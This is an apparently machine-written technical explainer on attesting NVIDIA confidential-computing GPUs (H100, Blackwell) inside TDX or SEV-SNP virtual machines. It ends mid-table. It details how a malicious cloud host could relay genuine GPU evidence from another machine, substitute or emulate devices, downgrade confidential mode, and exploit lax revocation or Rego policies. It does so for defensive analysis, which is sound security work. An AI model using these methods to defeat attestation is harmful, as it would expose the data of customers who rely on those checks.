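# Device substitution, evidence relay and mode spoofing against confidential GPU attestation

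## How a confidential GPU is attested, and what a malicious host can change

Confidential computing is a group of hardware features that keep data secret from whoever owns and runs the machine processing it. Encryption already protects files on disk and traffic on networks, but a program needs its data unencrypted while it works, so the hypervisor (the system software that creates virtual machines and shares the hardware among them) could always read that data from memory. With Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), the CPU encrypts the memory of a chosen virtual machine with a key that the hypervisor never holds. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential VM.

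Most AI work happens on GPUs, and a GPU needs the model's weights and the user's prompts in plaintext in its own memory. NVIDIA therefore built a matching protection into the H100, a data-centre GPU of its Hopper generation, and opened it to early users in July 2023. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) described the design for customers that month. The Blackwell generation also has this protection, and Red Hat counts the newer Rubin chips as the third generation in its May 2026 guide to running these GPUs on its OpenShift platform.

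A remote customer cannot see the hardware, so the protection is of little use without attestation. The hardware signs a statement about itself and what it is running, and someone checks that statement before any data moves. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the AMD technology, lists what an attacker could do otherwise: run the workload unencrypted while claiming it is encrypted, alter the code before loading it, or run a different program. A GPU adds a second device with its own evidence, and the two sets of evidence must describe the same machine.

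### The parties in one example

A hospital that wants a language model to summarise patient notes might rent a confidential VM with one H100 from a cloud company, run the model inside it, and send prompts to it over the internet.

The host is the cloud company, together with the hypervisor and everything else it runs on the physical server. By convention, the analysis treats the host as the attacker. Reshetova and Bilbao point out in the Linux kernel's documentation, *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, that trusting less software benefits even people who don't think the host is malicious. An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor has the same powers as a dishonest company, and so does a rogue administrator.

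The hospital is the relying party, meaning that it decides from the evidence whether to send the notes. It will rarely parse the evidence itself. A verifier usually does this, either as a piece of software or as an online service, and reports a result. Intel (2026) documents an arrangement with two verifiers. Intel's Trust Authority service checks the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPU's to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns a signed result. Intel also offers a local verifier for the GPU part, but it still gets its lists of acceptable firmware and its certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA therefore makes the chip, publishes the standard for judging it and usually checks the evidence too. The hospital already has to trust NVIDIA because it trusts the chip, but it should not treat the verifier's result as an independent check.

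### From power-on to the first prompt

Before the confidential VM exists, the host switches the GPU into confidential mode, which blocks host access to GPU memory and encrypts traffic to and from the VM. Nertney gives two ways to do this. The host can send commands over PCIe, the bus that connects the GPU to the rest of the server, or go through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use remotely. Lenovo Press publishes the host-side commands, a short script that sets the mode on each GPU in turn and then resets it. The change takes effect only on reset, when the GPU locks its memory until its firmware has wiped the contents. A malicious host would therefore be the one turning on the protection, and the hospital learns whether it did so only from signed evidence that comes later.

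The GPU then boots. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this stage and the ones after it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, using a server with AMD processors and eight H100s. Because NVIDIA publishes little about the internals, they instrumented the open-source parts of its driver and compared the results with patents and conference talks. In their account, a small processor on the chip, the Foundation Security Processor, starts first. It checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU and communicates with the driver. An engine named SEC2 starts next and appears to produce the attestation report. The driver supplies part of this firmware and places it in ordinary memory, where the host can alter it, but an altered image fails the signature check. The signature alone would not rule out an old release with a known flaw, since NVIDIA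 signed that one too. This is one reason Nertney calls checking the report a critical step even though all the firmware is signed.

In confidential mode the GPU closes most of its memory to the host and hides most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register hiding from the host's side by reading the whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned something. NVIDIA has not published what those positions do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to. Their scan only read the registers, so it does not show what a host could achieve by writing to them.

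The host creates the confidential VM and passes the GPU through to it, so the driver inside the VM controls the whole card. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) lists single-GPU pass-through for confidential mode on Hopper and two Blackwell products. The host also chooses the firmware, kernel and kernel command line that the VM starts with. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of AI models on this kind of system, argues that because a host-controlled hypervisor creates the VM, the VM should not be trusted until its evidence has been verified, and the link to the GPU should not be trusted until the VM has the GPU's attestation. The CPU measures what the host loads so that tampering can be detected. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the measured component changes.

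When the NVIDIA driver loads inside the VM, it opens an SPDM session with the GPU. SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, is an industry standard for authenticating a device and setting up an encrypted channel to it. The two ends run a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and both compute the same secret, while an eavesdropper who saw both values cannot. The driver and the GPU derive every later key from that secret. Gu and colleagues listed them, and they come to 44:

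- 32 for the copy engines, which move bulk data. The H100 has eight of these engines, and each uses separate keys for the two directions and for user and kernel software.
- 6 for the GPU System Processor.
- 6 for SEC2.

A plain Diffie-Hellman exchange protects a session against eavesdroppers but not against someone who answers in the GPU's place, so the session is secure only if the GPU proves its identity during setup.

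The GPU then produces its report, a signed statement of its identity, firmware and configuration. The requester supplies a nonce, a fresh random number that Nertney describes as having at least 128 bits, and the GPU includes it in the signed data. According to Gu and colleagues, the report holds 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. A chain of certificates links the signing key to NVIDIA.

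The verifier checks the measurements against reference values, NVIDIA's published list of acceptable measurements. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, fetches the list for those versions, verifies the list's signature and compares entry by entry. Because the report determines which list applies, an outdated release passes against its own list unless NVIDIA has revoked it. A relying party that wants recent firmware has to set its own minimum version.

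Separate evidence, the CPU quote, covers the software in the confidential VM. It is a statement that the CPU signs about the VM and the software measured in it. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes the quote as binding the measurement of what the host loaded to data that the guest chooses, under a hardware signature. The guest's data goes in the report data, a short field that software inside the VM can fill as it likes, usually with a hash. The hospital's VM might hash its own public key together with the hospital's nonce. A valid quote then shows that the key belongs to software running in that VM, so the hospital can encrypt its prompts to the key without the host being able to act as a man in the middle. The report data is also the obvious place to put anything that would link the CPU's evidence to the GPU's.

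Intel prefers composite attestation, in which a client program in the VM collects the CPU quote and the GPU reports and sends them together to the verifier, which checks them and returns one signed token with claims about both. Intel's sample token for two Blackwell GPUs lists each GPU's model name, device identifier, nonce, driver and VBIOS versions, and the result of the comparison with the reference values.

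NRAS also guards against repeated evidence. It stores each nonce with a hash of the device certificate's key for 24 hours and rejects a second request with the same pair. Nertney notes, however, that each server instance keeps its own record, so a repeat sent to another instance would get past this check. The relying party can check more reliably by comparing the nonce in the result with the one it sent, but only if it chose the nonce itself. If software inside the VM chooses the nonce, the relying party must first trust that software, which requires the CPU quote.

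Sources disagree on whether the GPU's session keys are available before or after attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the GPU as releasing its session keys only once the attestation chain validates. In NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) put the key exchange before attestation and allow programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform, to run only after attestation succeeds. Gu and colleagues, who observed the driver at work, also report that the keys are in place first. They write that once the checks pass, the user can choose to move the GPU into its ready state, which Google Cloud documents as a command typed inside the VM.

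If the GPU held back its keys, a bad GPU could never receive the hospital's data. But according to NVIDIA and Gu and colleagues, software in the VM sets the ready state, and it can do so without checking the GPU. The hospital therefore needs to know whether the VM image runs the GPU check before setting the ready state. It can learn this only from the CPU quote, by recognising the measurement of an image known to run the check first.

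A stricter design puts the gate outside the VM. In Red Hat's set-up, a separate key service holds the secrets, such as the key that decrypts the workload's container image. Software in the VM asks for a secret, receives a challenge, and answers with the CPU's evidence as primary and the GPU's as additional. The service has both checked, applies a policy to each, and by default releases the secret only if both are judged trustworthy. The hospital could use such a service to protect its notes.

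The H100 cannot read the confidential VM's private memory, so all data between them passes through a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary shared memory that the host can also see. To send a prompt to the GPU, the driver encrypts it inside private memory with a session key and copies the ciphertext to the bounce buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, verifies an authentication tag, and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. Answers take the same route in reverse. Both ends keep their own message counters, and each message's encryption depends on the count, so decryption fails if the host replays an old ciphertext. In 2023, Nertney put the bandwidth of this route at about 4 GB per second, limited by how fast the CPU could encrypt. On newer systems, TDISP, a PCI standard for attaching a device directly to a confidential VM's private memory, can remove the buffer.

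### What the host controls

Gu and colleagues spell out the attacker's powers in more detail than NVIDIA's papers do. The starting point is what the CPU vendors already concede. The host runs the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, and it may control the peripheral devices. For the GPU, they add that the host can:

- change the card's settings with NVIDIA's own tools or through the BMC
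- flash the VBIOS or update other firmware
- move a GPU from one confidential VM to another
- detach a GPU and reattach it, or pull it out of its slot
- read and alter all traffic on the link between CPU and GPU

The normal sequence gives some protection against each of these host actions, though its strength varies. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential mode the GPU limits the BMC's view to basic card health and disables the JTAG debugging port. Flashed firmware has to pass the signature check and then the comparison with reference values. Changing the mode requires a reset, which wipes memory and destroys the session keys, so the host cannot turn off protection and keep a running session alive. The same applies to detaching the card. Nertney adds that the GPU refuses to start a new SPDM session until it has been reset this way. These measures protect data already on the GPU,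 but they do not stop the host from swapping GPUs, and the GPU keeps no record of which confidential VM should own it.

Control of the PCIe link is the most useful of these powers, because the host has it before any keys exist. Reshetova and Bilbao treat the PCI configuration space, which an operating system uses to discover its hardware, as one of the interfaces exposed to an untrusted host. They also say that the host keeps full control of data passing between the guest and its devices, physical or virtual. The VM therefore knows the GPU only through responses that arrive over an interface the attacker controls. Those responses may come from a local H100, a program imitating one, or an H100 in another building with the host forwarding messages both ways. The VM can tell these cases apart only by cryptography.

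Two of the subtler inputs on the kernel documentation's list also affect attestation. A host can give the VM a false time, which can undermine checks for expired certificates. It can also feed poor randomness to the VM's random number generator, which can weaken nonces and Diffie-Hellman secrets. An image that performs its own GPU checks needs sources of time and randomness that the host does not supply.

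### What the vendors leave out

Every threat model here excludes denial of service, which is reasonable because nobody can stop a server's owner from unplugging it. The host can cut the power, starve the VM of CPU time or make attestation fail at will, and the vendors promise only that the keys won't outlive the session. The relying party therefore has to handle failed checks safely. If the hospital's software responds to one by falling back to an unattested GPU, the host can get the data by making attestation fail. Outages will also happen without malice. Intel warns that its service returns no token when NRAS is down and recommends retrying, which is safe as long as no data is sent in the meantime.

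The other exclusion is what Nertney and Mandakolathur call sophisticated physical attacks. Basic physical attacks are in scope, and the example they give is an interposer, a device that sits on the PCIe or memory bus and records the traffic. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the chip package to probe its internal connections or the high-bandwidth memory that shares the package with the GPU. They judge such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory, so the memory's protection depends on the packaging.

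How far the hospital can rely on the boundary depends on where its server is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Proof of Cloud* that attestation of a confidential VM certifies what code is running but not where it is running. Guards and locked cages may make a physical attack implausible in a company's data centre, but the evidence would look the same if the machine were in somebody's garage.

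The models also assume that certain parts are sound. *PAL*M* assumes a correct TDX implementation and trustworthy H100 hardware. Gu and colleagues stress that the confidential VM holds full privileges over its GPU, so compromising the VM also undermines the GPU's protection. They cite twelve works, both attacks and security reviews, that found flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX. Fixing these flaws depends on timely firmware and microcode updates. A host that has extracted a CPU's signing key can forge the quote itself.

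### Four facts, and the attack on each

The hospital needs four facts about the GPU before it sends any notes. A malicious host has a way to fake each one, and a different part of the evidence is relevant to each.

| What the relying party needs to know | How a host fakes it | What bears on it in the normal sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The device is a genuine GPU of the stated model | Presents an emulated device, or a lesser GPU under a false name | The signature on the GPU report and the certificates behind it |
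| The GPU is in confidential mode | Passes through a genuine H100 with the mode off or in a debugging variant | The measurements in the GPU report, compared with reference values |
| The GPU is attached to this confidential VM | Forwards a good report from a GPU elsewhere | The SPDM session, and whatever the VM puts in the report data |
| The data goes only to that GPU | Offers a second device or an unprotected path next to the attested one | The session keys, and the measured software that decides where data goes |

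Whether a GPU is genuine, whether it is in confidential mode and whether it is attached to the hospital's VM are largely independent facts, so checking the first two does not establish the third. A correctly configured H100 in another rack, with current firmware, will sign reports that pass every comparison with NVIDIA's reference values, even if it has no connection to the hospital's VM. In Intel's sample token, the claims for each GPU include a model, a device identifier, a matching nonce and a successful measurement result, but none of the claims identifies a confidential VM. Intel describes attesting the GPU alone as an incomplete solution for confidential computing. Even in the composite arrangement, its client collects the VM and GPU evidence separately, and the documentation allows for a GPU on a remote server.

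The debugging variant in the table is a real product setting, which Nertney describes as a developer mode. It keeps encryption on but unblocks the GPU's performance counters, which full confidential mode disables because an observer could use them to infer what a program is doing. A verifier that checks only for working encryption would not detect the difference.

Whether data stays on the attested GPU is the hardest of the four to determine from a report, because it depends on what the software in the VM does afterwards. If a program checks one GPU and then sends its work to whatever device the driver offers first, the check doesn't show that the work went to the attested GPU. The CPU quote helps only if the relying party knows how the measured image behaves.

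### Replay, relay and substitution

The words for these attacks get mixed up, and the defences differ, so the hospital's case is worth running through for each.

In a replay, the host presents old evidence as new. For example, it could record a good GPU report in March, when the H100 was properly configured, and hand over the same bytes in June, when the card is in a different state. The nonce prevents this because the hospital chose a new number in June, and the March signature covers an old one.

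In a relay, the host presents fresh evidence from a different, genuine device. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which deals with attestation of client applications, describes a relay as an attacker passing off valid evidence from another execution environment as the target's. Suppose the host owns two servers, one running the hospital's VM with an unprotected GPU and the other containing a properly configured H100. The hospital sends its nonce, the host forwards it to the H100, and the H100 returns a report that is correctly signed, matches the reference values and contains the right nonce. The report passes every check because it is accurate, but it describes a different machine from the one running the VM. A longer nonce or a shorter time limit does little to prevent this, since forwarding a message inside a data centre takes almost no time.

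The host can relay a GPU report from two places. On the network between the VM and the hospital, it can pair the VM's CPU quote with a GPU report that never passed through that VM. Checking the two documents separately will not reveal this. On the bus between the VM's driver and the device, it can return another GPU's report when honest software in the VM requests one. The network attack fails if the hospital has verified the VM's software and that software binds the GPU report to the CPU quote through the quote's report data. Against the bus attack, only a GPU report tied to the keys of the SPDM session would help.

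Binding is proof that two pieces of evidence describe parts of the same running system. *PRA-TLS* binds two components with a key that protected code can derive only on the same physical machine. One component encrypts the nonce under that key and the other decrypts it, so decryption fails if the request has gone to a different machine. Intel and AMD CPUs share no such factory secret with an NVIDIA GPU, so a GPU's binding has to come from the session or the software.

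In a substitution attack, the host replaces the GPU that the evidence describes with a different or emulated one. If it does this from the start, the substitute has no valid evidence of its own, so the host must also relay evidence from a genuine GPU. The host can instead wait until the genuine H100 has passed attestation, then detach it and attach another device. This requires no relay, because the evidence was genuine when the hospital checked it. However, the new device lacks the session's 44 keys and cannot decrypt traffic meant for the H100, so the driver would have to open a new session before any data could flow. Whether the swap succeeds then depends on whether the software in the VM requires a fresh GPU report before using that session.

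## Confirming that the device is a genuine GPU of the stated model

When a confidential VM boots, its kernel finds the GPU by reading PCI configuration space, which includes one number identifying the manufacturer and another identifying the product. These numbers are unsigned, and the hypervisor normally answers the read, so it can report an H100's identifiers for a cheaper card or for a program with no physical GPU.

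The host can also describe nonexistent hardware through ACPI tables, from which an operating system learns much of its hardware layout. The boot firmware passes these tables to the operating system, but in a virtual machine the hypervisor usually writes them. One table gives the address where the kernel should look for PCI configuration space, and others contain bytecode that the kernel interprets. A host can therefore declare a device, choose where its registers appear and supply code to go with it. This doesn't help an emulated GPU produce a signature. The larger danger is that the bytecode can read and write memory from inside the VM's kernel, at a lower level than the software that checks the GPU. To defend against this, the VM's firmware has to measure the tables before the kernel uses them, and the relying party has to know what measurement to expect.

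The model name and memory size that `nvidia-smi` prints are no better as evidence, because they come from the driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes loading a modified kernel driver and finding that GPU attestation still passed. A reply explains that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. An altered driver could therefore supply any model name alongside a valid GPU report. Only a CPU quote that covers the driver file would reveal the alteration.

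### The fake GPUs of io.net

Benchmark scores can be gamed too, although they look harder to fake because some hardware has to do the work. io.net, a marketplace that rents out strangers' GPUs and rewards the owners for connecting them, ran into this problem in April 2024. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes the chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, who wrote that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to join the network. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports his account that the network had recently appeared to have over half a million nodes. After running tests, the company counted 120,000 as verified, then found that people had gamed that number too, and settled on about 12,000 real, active GPUs. Some of the fakes were virtualised GPUs that others had put up for sale.

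The company published these figures itself while critics were questioning its numbers, and the attackers wanted rewards rather than data. Even so, about nine in ten of the nodes that had passed a test dropped out of the final count.

io.net now sets its suppliers an hourly puzzle, which it describes in *Proof of Work*. The device searches for a number that fits a pattern, such as a run of leading zeros, and the system also checks that the device has the video memory it reported, so that two cards with similar search speeds can't pass for each other. The test can load a device for up to 15 minutes in each hour. It makes inventing GPUs expensive, but the answer is only a number and does not identify the card that found it. A supplier could send the puzzle to a better GPU somewhere else.

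### The key in the chip

A signature from a key that only the genuine chip holds is much harder to imitate. NVIDIA burns such a key, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on each GPU during manufacture, and Gu and colleagues report that only the SEC2 engine can read it. At boot, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key. The GPU signs its reports with the attestation key rather than the identity key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and four more certificates link the chip to NVIDIA.

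| Certificate | Supplied by | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | The public key for checking reports, signed with the chip's identity key |
| Device identity | GPU | This particular chip is an NVIDIA GPU, signed by NVIDIA's provisioning authority |
| Provisioner | Driver | The authority that certifies individual chips |
| Model | Driver | The link between that authority and the root |
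| Root | Driver, then replaced by the verifier's own copy | NVIDIA's self-signed starting point |

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Python verifier explains that the verifier collects all of this through the driver's management library. A root certificate signs itself, so anybody can create one in NVIDIA's name. A host that controlled the driver could use a false root to sign a false model certificate, and continue down the chain to an attestation key held by an emulator. Every signature in that chain would verify. To prevent this, the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy, so the signature on the false model certificate fails to verify.

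The verifier must get its copy of the root certificate by a route the host cannot alter. NVIDIA ships a copy with its attestation software, so if the check runs inside the VM, that file must be part of the measured image. The verifier's settings need the same protection. The Python verifier's options, listed in NVIDIA's *Usage*, include the path to the root certificate for reference values and the addresses of the services that supply reference values and revocation status. Someone who can change those options can choose the reference values and revocation status the verifier receives.

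### Revocation

In the sample output in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation*, the certificate chain for the GPU report expires on the last day of 9999, so in practice NVIDIA can withdraw a GPU's identity only by revoking its certificate. If someone extracted a chip's fused key, an emulator could use it to sign reports describing any firmware, and those reports would pass until NVIDIA found out and revoked the certificate.

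The verifier asks NVIDIA about each certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to ask an issuer whether it has revoked a certificate. The default settings in NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* require the answer "good" and a nonce that matches the one in the query. The host carries the VM's network traffic, so without the nonce it could replay a "good" answer recorded before the certificate was revoked. NVIDIA lets users turn the nonce off for systems that cache answers for speed, and recommends HTTPS as a partial substitute. The sample query in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the status service turns off both the nonce and the check of the answer's signature. A verifier should not copy those settings, though they are fine for looking up a certificate by hand. It also should not treat a missing answer as "good", because the host can block the query.

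A certificate hold is easier to overlook. NVIDIA places a hold on the certificate that signs a set of reference values to mark the driver or firmware as early-access software. NVIDIA's command-line tool refuses such software unless the user passes `--allow-cert-hold`, according to the tool's *Introduction*. A team might set this option to try a pre-release driver and forget to remove it. Its verifier would then accept early-access software from any host. The results still record the hold in a warning field and in the certificate's revocation reason, but somebody has to check those fields.

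A hold on a GPU's own certificate would be more serious because it would cast doubt on the device. The results give separate revocation reasons for the GPU report, the driver's reference values and the VBIOS's reference values, so a relying party can tolerate a hold on test software and still reject a device whose own certificate is on hold.

### Comparing the records and the model

After validating the certificate chain, the verifier checks the GPU report's signature and compares the 64 measurement records with the reference values. These values come in two signed files, one for the driver release and one for the VBIOS, and the verifier also uses its own root certificate to authenticate them. If both files set an active value for the same position, NVIDIA's verifier reports an error instead of choosing one.

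The results come back as a list of claims, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines. A few of them describe the device itself:

- `hwmodel`, the hardware model
- `ueid`, a unique identifier for the individual GPU
- a firmware match, which is true if the firmware identifier in the certificate agrees with the one in the report
- an architecture check, which NVIDIA defines as true for its Ampere or Hopper generations

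The firmware match ties the report's contents to the certified key, so a device whose firmware has changed can't present the certificate from its earlier state. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a separate remote-service error for a firmware mismatch, alongside errors for revoked certificates and for chains that do not lead to NVIDIA. According to the guide, attestation also fails unless there are exactly five certificates.

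A genuine GPU of the wrong model causes no error, because the architecture check is too broad to catch it and the verifier has no way to check which model the customer ordered. The relying party has to compare `hwmodel` with the expected model in its own policy, written in the Rego language. NVIDIA's example policies don't do this. The one in the command-line tool's introduction checks that the device is a GPU and tests its secure boot and debug settings. The one in *Configuring attestation* checks only the device type and the measurement result. A customer who copied either would accept any GPU that NVIDIA's verifier recognises.

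The second example may have a worse fault. It refers to the measurement result, a string that is either "success" or "fail", without comparing it to anything. Rego treats any defined value except false as true, so the line would probably accept "fail" as well as "success". The verifier may reject a mismatch before the policy runs, but a policy ought to compare the string explicitly.

The model string may not distinguish two products built on the same chip, such as the H100 and H200. NVIDIA's sample value for a network switch is "LS_10 A01 FSP BROM", which seems to name a chip, its revision and its boot code, and GPU strings may follow the same pattern. Checking the VBIOS version, or comparing the GPU's identifier with a list of those the customer has rented, would narrow down the model further.

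Receiving the wrong GPU model is partly a billing problem for the hospital, because any GPU that passes attestation is still protected. It also affects security if the hospital chose the model it ordered for a feature such as direct access to the VM's private memory.

### A real signature from somewhere else

If the hospital uses its own root, gets live revocation answers, and finds matching records and the correct model, it knows that a genuine H100 signed the report. That H100 may not be attached to the hospital's VM, because an emulated device can relay the request to a real GPU elsewhere. The identifier in the claims will then correctly identify that other GPU. Checking it against the provider's inventory won't help if the provider is the one forwarding the request.

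NVIDIA's command-line tool accepts GPU evidence from a file in place of a live device, for offline work. Its Python verifier has a test option that uses fixed GPU information when the machine has no GPU. Both are reasonable for developers, but if either were left in a production image's start-up script, the image could report success with no GPU installed, even without an attack. This is one more reason for the relying party to know what the measured image does.

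### Timing a GPU instead of trusting its key

Some researchers have tried to identify GPUs by how fast they compute, without a vendor key. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach because attackers have extracted hardware secrets before and many GPUs have no attestation hardware. It was built for the A100, the Ampere data-centre card that preceded the H100.

SAGE's verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, inside an SGX enclave, Intel's protected environment for a single program. It loads a program onto the GPU and sends it a random challenge. The program computes a checksum over its own code, in an order that depends on the challenge, and returns it. The verifier computes the same checksum and times the GPU's response. The program keeps all 108 of the A100's compute blocks busy and uses nearly all their registers, so a tampered version has no spare capacity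 and returns a late or wrong answer. A software emulator or a slower card should also fail badly. If the answer is right and on time, the two sides use the checksum as a short-lived secret to authenticate a Diffie-Hellman exchange.

The margins are thin, though. Over 100 runs the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. Ivanov and colleagues set the alarm at 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

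0.4941 + 2.5 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.4964 seconds

With one extra do-nothing instruction in the loop, the fastest time was 0.4966 seconds, just over the threshold. That experiment left out the self-modifying code that SAGE needs against an attacker who runs an altered copy of the program while computing the checksum over the original. With that code included, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak speed, which leaves room for an attacker's instructions. An inner loop restored full speed but raised the verifier's computation time to 497 seconds on an AMD processor and 2,337 seconds on an Intel one. The prototype therefore did not combine its most sensitive detection with its full defence in a practical amount of computing time.

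Forwarding is a problem here too. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the exact GPU configuration and tests the fastest GPU in the machine. They rely on network delay to expose a GPU in another machine, and propose shortening the run until the delay exceeds the tolerance. This is sound in principle, because the time a faster remote GPU saves shrinks with the length of the run while the network delay stays fixed. But the prototype's tolerance was about 2.25 milliseconds, and a message can cross a data centre and return in well under a millisecond, so an identical A100 in the next rack would probably have passed. Their experiments measured the effect of added instructions and did not try a remote GPU. The verifier also needs a clock that the host can't slow down.

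*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how long each compute block takes to reach different regions of memory. The pattern comes from the chip's physical layout, and an ordinary customer's program can measure it. On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the median variation was 0.09 clock cycles, and every later map of these times had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. The method also distinguishes classes of hardware. An H200's compute blocks split into two groups of 66, and crossing between them added 31 cycles, while an older V100 showed no split.

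The evidence that this method can prove a GPU's identity is weaker than its 100% accuracy suggests. The classifier had to tell an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with different numbers of compute blocks. Alpay and Alpay did not test two cards of the same model, and they cite earlier fingerprinting work for that case. The method also needs an earlier measurement for comparison, and a customer renting a GPU for the first time has only measurements supplied by the host, if any.

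Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint defeats forwarding, since a GPU elsewhere would not reproduce the enrolled card's map. But a host could enrol a genuine GPU, run the customer's work on another and send each later probe back to the first, which would still produce the right map. The host might not even need to keep the first GPU running. Their certificate is a set of hashes over the program, its settings and the measured summary, with no nonce from the verifier, and the timings come from the device under test, so an emulated GPU could return a stored map with a little noise added. The method would catch a provider that quietly moved a job to another card, which makes it useful on GPUs with no confidential mode. Where a GPU supports vendor attestation, Alpay and Alpay rate that as the stronger evidence.

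## Confirming that confidential mode is on

A valid signature from a genuine H100 doesn't show that confidential mode is on. The GPU uses the same fused identity key and starts from NVIDIA-signed firmware whether the mode is on or off. The hospital's certificate and model checks can therefore succeed on a GPU whose memory the host can read, so the hospital needs separate evidence of the mode.

### Four modes and what each leaves exposed

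Confidential mode is off by default. Gu and colleagues explain that when it is off, host administrators can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory through the Base Address Registers (BARs), the address windows through which the server accesses a PCIe device. Running the workload in a confidential VM does not fix this. The CPU still blocks the GPU from the VM's private memory, so the driver has to copy prompts into shared memory first. The prompts stay in plaintext there because a GPU with the mode off has no session key to decrypt them.

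In confidential mode, the GPU closes its firewalls, encrypts its traffic to and from the VM, and turns off the performance counters that profiling tools read.

Developer mode exists to give programmers access to performance counters. NVIDIA's descriptions of it conflict. Nertney and Mandakolathur write in their white paper that every encryption path and bounce buffer stays active and that only the counters become accessible. An earlier NVIDIA blog post describes it as a partial mode "with security protections disabled and performance counters enabled". The white paper is newer and more specific, so it is probably the better guide.

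Open counters would be a problem even if the encryption stays on, because timing data could reveal details of the workload. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* had to enable what it calls GPU debug mode, apparently the same setting as developer mode, to time individual pieces of work sent to the GPU. Its synthetic language model sends about 181 pieces of work for each step of text generation, five for each of its 36 layers and one for the final output. Anyone who saw that sequence could work out how many layers the model has. NVIDIA doesn't make clear whether the host can read the counters in developer mode or only software in the VM can.

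Protected PCIe mode is for servers with eight Hopper GPUs joined by four NVSwitch chips, all assigned to one confidential VM. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic between the GPUs. NVIDIA also warns that this mode can't replace its encryption keys during a session, so an attacker with physical or superuser access could collect ciphertext for as long as the VM runs and then try to break the key. Getting new keys requires terminating the VM and launching it again. If a session runs long enough to use up its message counters, transfers fail and the application crashes. The customer loses some work, but no data leaks. These risks are small for a hospital that restarts its VM now and then.

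### Who sets the mode, and why it needs a reset

The host sets the mode before the VM exists. In the Blackwell benchmark, confidential and ordinary runs differed on the GPU by a single bit, which the experimenters set through a register. Lenovo Press documents confidential mode and protected PCIe as separate settings, and its script turns protected PCIe off before turning confidential mode on.

Large operators often automate this. In Kubernetes, which runs containers across many servers, an administrator sets a label on the server to the desired mode (on, off or protected PCIe). NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* describes a second label that holds the mode last applied successfully, or "failed". Developer mode isn't among the listed values, so an operator who sticks to the labels is less likely to select it by accident. But both labels come from the host's management software,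 so the hospital can't rely on them if the host is malicious.

According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU can keep the setting in an EEPROM, a small memory chip on the card that holds its contents without power. A change to the setting takes effect only at the next reset, because the firmware applies the mode while the GPU boots. The firmware first wipes the GPU's state and memory, then sets up the firewall, and only then enables PCIe. The host therefore can't reach the memory before the firewall is up, and it can't read notes the hospital has already loaded by turning the mode off.

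Because of this delay, the stored setting can differ from the mode the GPU is running in. If a host writes "on" and skips the reset, a check that reads only the stored setting would pass even though the GPU has no protection.

### Downgrading the GPU

A downgrade attack makes two parties use weaker protection than they could have used. Here the host's simplest option is to create the hospital's VM without first turning on confidential mode. The driver in the VM then detects an ordinary GPU.

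The ready state doesn't stop this. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the driver refuses work until software sets the ready state, but the notes describe this only for full confidential mode. A GPU with the mode off presumably accepts work at once, as it would in any ordinary VM. The hospital therefore needs the software in the VM to refuse such a GPU.

The host can also wait until the GPU has passed attestation, then write a new setting and force a reset. The reset wipes the hospital's data from the GPU, so that data is safe. But if the VM's software automatically reloads the driver and restarts the language model, the next prompt goes to a GPU in whatever mode the host chose, so the software must run the check each time the driver loads, not only at the first boot.

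A downgrade to developer mode is harder to notice. The GPU runs the same programs, probably with the same encryption, and sets its own ready state, so a user inside the VM would see nothing unusual.

### What the register scan measured

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State ran the most direct published test of what confidential mode changes on the host's side. They read the whole register window with the mode off and again with it on, and sorted the results into non-zero values, zeros and error codes.

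| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | 11.81% (the remainder) | 99.78% |

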